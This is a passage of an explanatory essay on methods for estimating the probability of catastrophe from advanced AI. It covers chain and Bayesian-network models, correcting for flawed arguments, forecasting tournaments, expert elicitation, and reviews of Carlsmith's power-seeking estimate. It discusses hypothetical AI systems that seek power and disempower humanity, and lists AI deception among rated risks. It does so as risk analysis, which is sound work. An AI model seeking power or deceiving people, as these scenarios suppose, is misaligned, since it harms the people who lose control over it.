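Froolow simulated thousands of races, drawing the dates at random and keeping each step's probability fixed so that only the structure could change the result. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk because it gave researchers more time.

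The reduction is less reassuring than it seems, because much of the missing probability went to other disasters that happened first. The reduction also depends on how the dates move together. In the nine-combination example, if fast progress in AI brings both dates forward and slow progress pushes both back, the only possible pairs are 2040 with 2045, 2050 with 2055, and 2060 with 2065, so the solution always arrives five years too late to prevent anything.

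Froolow didn't claim that the new model was better than Carlsmith's in every respect. It assumes that alignment is a single discovery that removes all the danger, and that researchers are short of time, when they might instead be short of money or expertise. Carlsmith's model avoids those mistakes because it is less detailed.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

An analyst can try several structures and still have missed the right one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a way to allow for this. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and the argument is flawed, and those two cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up to the total:

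P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The first term is 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under one in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original estimate, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the calculation gave one in a billion instead, the total would fall by only about 1%.

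This matters most for very small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The paper argues that such a number is not robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is so much larger.

Most published probabilities of AI disaster are, as *Big bang, low bar* puts it, "very far from tiny". If Carlsmith's argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, his 5.1% estimate would stay between 5.0% and 6.0%, however high or low the risk would be if the argument were flawed. But a 1% chance of a flaw would be remarkably low for a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet. If that chance were 50%, the overall risk could be anywhere from 2.6% to 52.6%.

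The correction can also lower an estimate. Someone who calculates a 99% risk, but allows a 10% chance that the calculation is flawed and a 30% risk if it is, should give an estimate of about 92%. The correction should be applied only once. If the sceptics who gave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe had already allowed for mistakes in their own reasoning, correcting their estimate again would count the same doubt twice.

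**The chance of a flaw.** Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. This is a minimum, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Another way to estimate the chance of a flaw is to count the steps in an argument. One analysis of whether a collider could create a dangerous form of matter took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

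Ord and colleagues also divide the question into three parts, which are easier to judge separately:

P(sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate | theory is adequate) × P(calculation is correct)

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his time didn't include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. For a model of AI catastrophe, calculation is probably the smallest concern of the three. If an analyst gives the theory an 80%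 chance of being right, the model 60% and the calculation 98%, the argument has a 47% chance of being sound.

**The risk if the argument is flawed** is harder to set. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests that if an argument is flawed, people should move back towards what they would have believed without it. For example, if a forecasting model makes one candidate almost certain to win an election, and the model turns out to be broken, the candidate's chance returns towards 50%. But a mistaken model of a lottery with a billion players gives no reason to move away from a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, because that was already the sensible starting point.

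For AI catastrophe, people disagree about the starting point. They will start very low if they compare predictions of it with earlier predictions of the end of the world, none of which came true, and much higher if they compare AI with a more intelligent species arriving on Earth. The best an analyst can do may be to show the total for a range of values, as the table does for a calculated risk of one in a million.

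| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

An analyst can also work backwards from the most risk that a decision-maker would accept. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. The destruction of the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of that quality had a serious flaw, defenders of the experiment would need a reason to believe that the chance of disaster in the flawed case was below 0.15%.

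Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though no argument is ever certain. Nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They add that using several independent arguments can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. The collider's defenders argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep their electric charge and so be harmless, and that if neither were true, similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

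### Event chains and Bayesian networks

Carlsmith's estimate follows one path through a series of events. A Bayesian network can show more of the links between them. It represents each event or condition as a point on a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Each point has a table that gives its probabilities under every combination of its causes.

Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, there is an 80% chance that a deployed system seeks power and a 60% chance that people then fail to contain it. If it is easy, the chances are 20% and 10%. The network gives a risk of 48% in the hard case and 2% in the easy case, so the overall risk is 25%.

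An analyst using a simple chain might take the average for each step, 50% and 35%, and get 17.5%. The right value for the second step is 50%, because if a system seeks power, that is evidence that alignment is hard. With that value the chain also gives 25%. But the expert has to make the adjustment mentally, while the network makes it automatically.

The network can also be updated on new evidence. If a system seeks power and people contain it, the probability that alignment is hard still rises from 50% to 64%, and the risk from another system of the same kind rises from 25% to 31%. A chain that contains only the two steps can't be updated this way because it has no variable for whether alignment is hard.

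However, an event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, and experts struggle to supply even a few good ones. A standard network also can't contain loops. To represent a warning that leads to a ban, which then weakens oversight, which then produces more warnings, the analyst would have to add a separate copy of each event for every period. Touzet and colleagues note that the diagram is itself a strong assumption and is difficult to validate fully. Two experts who disagree about which arrows belong in it still have a structural disagreement, although the diagram makes it easier to see.

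### Several models at once

Since no structure is clearly right, analysts can use several. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the findings of a workshop they organised of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants were close to agreeing that the field should expect to need many models. They reasoned that a model showing whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard works best, and that comparing models built on different assumptions reveals which assumptions matter.

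Weather forecasters combine models by averaging their predictions, giving more weight to models that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues see this as a possible approach for AI, but it would be difficult to copy because models of AI catastrophe have no record of scored predictions, which weather models add to every day. The weights used in the average would therefore be further judgments. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they all take their numbers from the same few experts.

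The workshop's more useful suggestion is to check whether different models rank safety measures in the same order. Suppose one model puts the risk at 2%, with outside audits cutting it to 1% and staff training to 1.8%. Another puts it at 30%, with audits cutting it to 18% and training to 28%. The risk estimates differ by a factor of 15, but audits reduce the risk more than training in both models. A government that can afford only one measure could therefore choose audits without settling which estimate is right. It couldn't tell from the ranking whether audits were worth their cost, because that depends on how large the risk is.

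Participants also warned that any model covers only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still help to compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe, and there is no accepted test for whether a set of scenarios is complete enough. Grossi's unknown safeguards are also a reason for caution about treating these estimates as lower bounds, because omitting ways to avoid disaster makes a model's estimate too high. Most models probably omit some of these as well as some routes to disaster.

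The workshop also identified partial ways to check a model without waiting for a catastrophe. One is to see whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If the order keeps changing, the model is a poor guide to what to study next. A model that passes this test is at least coherent, though it can still be wrong.

Experiments can test single parts of a model. Developers already run studies in which novice hackers attempt a task with full access to an AI system, to see how much the system improves their performance. Analysts could compare the result with what their risk model assumed for that step before adding the new data to the model. Ord and colleagues propose a related test of whether a model that predicts rare disasters also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones.

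Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording every assumption, with the evidence for it and how confident the analysts are. When a much more capable AI system appears, or criminals adopt a new kind of attack, the analysts can find the assumptions that no longer hold. Most participants thought such events should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule alone would be too slow when AI was changing quickly and wasteful when it wasn't.

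## Testing the judgments of experts and forecasters

Most of the numbers in these risk models are opinions, whether they come from Carlsmith, Froolow's survey respondents or SaferAI's experts. Analysts can't check most of these numbers against events, but they can test the people who supply them by asking each person the same question in several formats, comparing that person's answers to related questions, and scoring their forecasts about the near future. Analysts can then give more weight in the final estimate to people who score well.

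### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute. The superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within about two years. The experts worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

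According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament covered 59 questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be scored in time to pay the winners, the institute offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

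The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, except for the AI column, which repeats the figures given earlier. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Catastrophe, any cause | Extinction, any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% | 3% (AI experts only) |
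| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that discussion over four months didn't materially change either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since their forecasts wouldn't be tested for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

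The format may also be part of the reason. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described slow written exchanges, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and no longer remembering the details clearly when it came. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, because 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruism gives AI risk a high priority.

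The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because someone with typical opinions can easily predict what other people think, whether or not those opinions are correct.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates and asked them to give their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to give their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

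| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The lower answers aren't necessarily better. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043% by 2100, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's second answer, for all causes together, is about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' figure for natural causes alone. People may have based their first answer on the percentages they usually see, which are mostly between 1 and 99, and their second on the very small odds in the examples.

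The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the "1 in X" format or the examples mattered more. Readers of the announcement suggested separating the two effects by expressing the same tiny probabilities in percentages, or by using the odds format with more ordinary examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. An experimenter could randomly assign people to each combination of format and examples.

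A partial explanation is that people perceive the same probability differently depending on how it is written. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than 1 in 20. Someone who thinks extinction is "possible but very unlikely" might therefore write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on another, and mean the same thing both times.

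An institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still matter. If changing the format reduced the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both medians for AI extinction would be close to 1 in 300,000. Karger, the institute's research director, concedes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

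Until they do, an analyst should ask people for the estimate in both forms and show them any contradiction between their answers. It can also help to ask someone who has given a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction whether they really think extinction is less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

### Checking related answers

Changing the wording of a question can also produce contradictions. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment from any future advances in AI, but 10% among other researchers who were asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

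The AI Impacts surveys also ask about dates in two ways. They give some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and ask for the year by which a milestone has that chance of happening. They give others a year and ask for the probability that the milestone happens by then. Respondents who are given the year tend to predict later arrival. An analyst who asks only one version could mistake the effect of the wording for the respondents' opinion about AI.

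Comparing one person's answers for different dates can reveal less obvious problems. Suppose someone in 2026 gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and 12% by 2100. If the first ten years pass safely, those answers imply only a 2.2% chance over the next 64 years. The person may have a reason for expecting most of the danger in the first ten years, but they should be able to explain it.

Totals should also match their parts. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. These add up to less than half of their 1% median for extinction from all causes. A group's medians don't have to add up exactly, and other causes account for some of the difference, but it would still be worth asking each forecaster what makes up the rest.

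### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. This can remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding a question, and it makes people less likely to defer to the most famous member of the panel. The study ran from September to November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

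For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Assuming no additional measures against AI risks, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people. When they assumed practical, cost-effective measures, they lowered that figure to 12% but still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

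These numbers are not comparable with the tournament's. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy, so one extremely costly cyberattack would qualify. The tournament required about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with such demanding definitions gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

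The answer format may also have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea what to expect could put 20 points on each of the five levels, which would give a 20% chance of catastrophe. The panel's averages for the four most severe risks ranged from 16.6% to 21.5%. Researchers could test this simply by splitting the catastrophic level in two, for example at 100 million deaths, and seeing whether people then assigned more points to catastrophe overall.

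Another useful test would have been to ask the panel for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks leads to a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the panel's answers would imply a chance of at least 89%. If the catastrophes always happened together, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing a conclusion about the overall chance, since they didn't ask for it and the risks are probably correlated.

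The study is better evidence of which risks experts consider most serious, because the experts used the same scale for every risk. But even the ranking depends on the question, since overreliance on AI ranked 20th when experts rated severity but 8th when they named their top three concerns. Each expert rated severity only within their own fields, and people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues.

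### A lecture at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured how much people's estimates changed in about an hour. Soares, who objected to Carlsmith's long chain of steps, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

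In two matched surveys, 89 people were told to assume that AI companies faced little outside interference, then chose one of seven ranges for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Of these, 54 gave the same answer both times, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median shifted more, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, whose midpoints are 20 percentage points apart.

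Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject gave a higher answer after the event, and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts gave a lower answer, and none gave a higher one. The audience's average confidence also rose, although the event provided arguments but no new observations of AI systems.

A good argument is a legitimate reason to change an estimate, especially for a newcomer. But no comparable audience heard a sceptic give the main talk, so the survey can't show whether people were swayed by good arguments or by hearing mostly one side. The audience had also chosen to attend, may have felt pressure to agree, and was answering a survey that the speaker co-wrote. A stronger test would randomly assign people to speakers with opposing views and ask for their estimates again a month later.

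### Scores on questions that resolve

Consistent answers can still be wrong, so it helps to compare forecasts with outcomes. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. But both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension,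 and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

A separate contest gave a similar result. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

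These results are a reason to distrust superforecasters' dates for new AI capabilities. They are weaker evidence against their extinction estimates, because the tournament's two groups disagreed mostly about what would follow powerful AI, not about whether it would arrive. The most and least worried participants also gave similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Scoring those answers therefore can't show whose long-term estimates are better.

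Some evidence suggests that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe forecasting skill as a stable trait. But their data came from two seasons of a tournament on world politics, where forecasters get regular feedback.

There is less evidence on longer-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with long-range forecasts, but an analyst can't assume it helps equally with every subject.

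### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a way to turn such scores into weights, which he set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. It works like this:

1. The analyst prepares seed questions about quantities in the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For every seed question and every question of real interest, each expert gives a low, middle and high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle value and a 95% chance that it is below the high value.
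3. The analyst calculates a calibration score from the seed questions. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should be below the low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high values. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck.
4. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.
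5. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst combines the remaining experts' distributions in proportion to their weights.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the low value, four fall between the low and middle values, five fall between the middle and high values, and none falls above the high value, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. For the second, three true answers fall below the low value, three fall above the high value, and two fall in each of the middle intervals, which gives a score of about 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score is three times as high because of narrower ranges, the first expert gets over 99% of the weight.

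Performance weighting would suit the cyber study, where an analyst could use recent counts of attacks or average ransom payments as seed questions. It is harder to apply to Carlsmith's fifth step because AI systems have never taken power from humanity. An expert who accurately predicts next year's AI test scores may know little about whether governments could regain control of a dangerous system. For such steps, performance weights can give the false impression that someone has tested the estimate.

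### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these probabilities. They say governments must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and that all three ways of justifying a probability fail for existential risk from AI. They do not object in principle to giving a probability for a unique event.

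Inductive estimates are based on how often similar events have happened. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents this way because they have records of many similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn little from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

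Deductive estimates come from a theory of how the world works. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no similar theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need from comparisons with the brain, but this relies on assumptions with much weaker support and doesn't address loss of control.

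Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective estimates of AI risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks, though a good one might still be a reason to trust the forecaster's judgment. They imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to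 the actual outcome.

The number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck can easily hide a small difference in skill. If both predict the same events, about 100,000 are enough. If the events also all have a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A tournament of rare events could therefore identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks. But it couldn't show that skill at predicting rare weather, for example, carries over to AI, so the lack of events similar to an AI catastrophe is the more serious problem.

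Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecaster for giving almost no chance to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of their range.

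That last point is overstated. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that such scores reward people for reporting the mean of their range. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk is 0.1%, and a 25% chance that it is 10%, should report about 2.6%. They should also use that number when deciding what to do, as in the earlier bet on two coins.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either, so governments should also ask whether their policies would help if the risk were high. The same objection applies to the essay's claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, because that claim is also a prediction about unprecedented events.

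The essay answers that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for deciding who must make a case to the public, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. The essay argues more persuasively against quoting a survey median in a policy debate without explaining where it came from.

Another reader pointed out that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk. If people would certainly divert an asteroid, its chance of causing extinction is close to zero, but people still need to divert it. A low estimate for AI may already assume that governments will act. A question should therefore state which policies to assume, as Saeri and colleagues did with their two scenarios.

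### Language models as simulated experts

Experts are hard to recruit, so some analysts ask language models to play the role of experts, as SaferAI did in eight of its nine cyber scenarios. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times, so analysts can easily test the effect of using percentages, odds or different wording, but these tests don't show whether the model's answers are any good.

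Researchers can score language models on questions whose outcomes become known. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which each human forecaster answered 20 of 200 questions, and researchers compared the models with the humans' combined answers. A model that reaches "superforecaster level" on such a test has matched a group of people on questions with known outcomes, so the same objections apply to its estimate of extinction risk as to theirs. The questions have to concern events after the model's training data ends, because otherwise that data might contain the answers.

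The bigger problem is that language models learn from text that includes published estimates of AI risk and the arguments for them. If a model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, it may be repeating Carlsmith or the AI Impacts survey. In that case, an analyst who averages its answer with theirs counts the same opinion twice. Once the analyst publishes the result, later models can learn from it too. Developers also train their models how to discuss sensitive subjects, which may include the dangers of their own products.

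Asking one model to play several experts adds little independent evidence. If n estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. Five human experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent experts, while five characters played by the same model, with a correlation of 0.9, are equivalent to about 1.1. Close agreement among the five characters is therefore almost no evidence that they are right, and an analyst who treats it as a consensus will make the final range too narrow.

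## Putting an estimate before opposed reviewers

Analysts who test their own estimates choose the tests, and may never try the one that would most weaken the estimate. One remedy is to give the estimate to people who have a reason to find fault with it, such as known critics or two camps that disagree with each other.

### The Reactor Safety Study

US nuclear regulators put an estimate before opposed reviewers in the 1970s, with the Reactor Safety Study. The Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, to advise Congress on liability law for nuclear accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its successor as reactor regulator, published the final version in October 1975. The press release put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, as quoted in papers the NRC's chairman later sent to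 Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

The regulator's staff had already checked the work. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that the staff thought parts of the calculation optimistic but were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low. Outside critics were less satisfied, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. In July 1977 the NRC set up a group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Some members had criticised it, some had defended it and others were new to it. The group spent a year on the review and heard from NRC staff, the nuclear industry, and worried scientists and citizens.

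In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study they reviewed had set the probability of a core melt too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. The study dealt poorly with cases where one event disables several components at once, which probably lowered the estimate. It also gave no credit to operators who improvise during an accident, which raised it. But the group was certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because the study had too little data and used some questionable statistics.

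The operating record couldn't settle the matter. The largest commercial reactors had run for a combined 300 years or so without a core melt. If the true rate were 1% per reactor per year, a record that clean would still have about a 5% chance of occurring, so the record ruled out only rates above roughly 1%. Anyone who gave a much lower figure was relying on the calculation. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, doubted that the method could give high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience, and the group printed his doubt in a footnote.

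People on both sides could largely accept the finding about the error bounds. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed with it. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compares the review with earlier work for the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but also that the error bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13.

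In January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped regarding the overall risk figure as reliable. Hendrie told Congress that the NRC had also instructed its staff to send out the study only with the group's report attached, and to find out which past licensing decisions had relied on the study. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents if they had enough data.

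Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting those rankings, in which routine disturbances, small leaks of coolant and human error were important contributors to the risk. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, all three combined in the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Setting the terms of a review

Reviewers should understand the subject and hold different public positions. If every reviewer is a critic, defenders of the estimate can easily dismiss the result. It also helps if the author doesn't choose the reviewers, or if two organisations choose them separately. When the NRC published a draft of a later reactor risk study in June 1989, it sponsored one review and the American Nuclear Society sponsored another.

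The reviewers need enough material to rerun the calculation. Lewis and colleagues called the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) "inscrutable" because they found it very hard to follow any calculation from beginning to end. Reviewers should also see whatever the public will see. The study's executive summary was by far its most widely read part, but it didn't emphasize the uncertainties enough. It answered questions such as whether a nuclear plant could explode like an atom bomb, and Lewis told the NRC that it was really a public statement that reactors were safe.

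Before any discussion, each reviewer should write down their own estimate, the step they dispute most, and what evidence would change their mind and by how much. The author should write down what they expect the reviewers to say and how much they would change their own estimate if the reviewers said something different. Otherwise the author can decide afterwards that the criticism was no surprise and that the estimate already allowed for it.

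Someone also has to track the replies. The NRC received more than 1,800 pages of comments on the Reactor Safety Study, and the Lewis group found that the study team had ignored or evaded some good ones. But the group complained that a peer comment on reactor safety had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything", so serious criticism was hard to find among the rest. A log can reduce both problems if each entry gives the objection, the number or link it would change, the author's reply, and whether the objector accepts it.

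Open Philanthropy used a simpler system for Carlsmith's report. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is one reviewer's completed form, which has a fixed set of questions. By default Carlsmith would see the answers, but reviewers could email anything private to a colleague. Carlsmith then published many of the reviews, with some of his responses.

A review can be useful even if the reviewers don't agree. The Lewis group didn't settle the size of the risk, but it gave the NRC good reason to stop quoting a single number and to keep using the rankings. Other useful results are a revised estimate, or a list of unresolved disagreements that shows how much each one affects the total. Reviewers who disagree with the rest should be able to say so under their own names, as von Hippel did.

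### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed with him

Carlsmith collected the responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Open Philanthropy first sought reviews from researchers and later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect more from 21 superforecasters. The table compares Carlsmith's original values with the superforecasters' medians and the answers of two academic reviewers, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad.

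| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Tarsney | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced planning systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power | 65% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
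| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 80% | 98% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** | **3.5%** | **0.00002%** |

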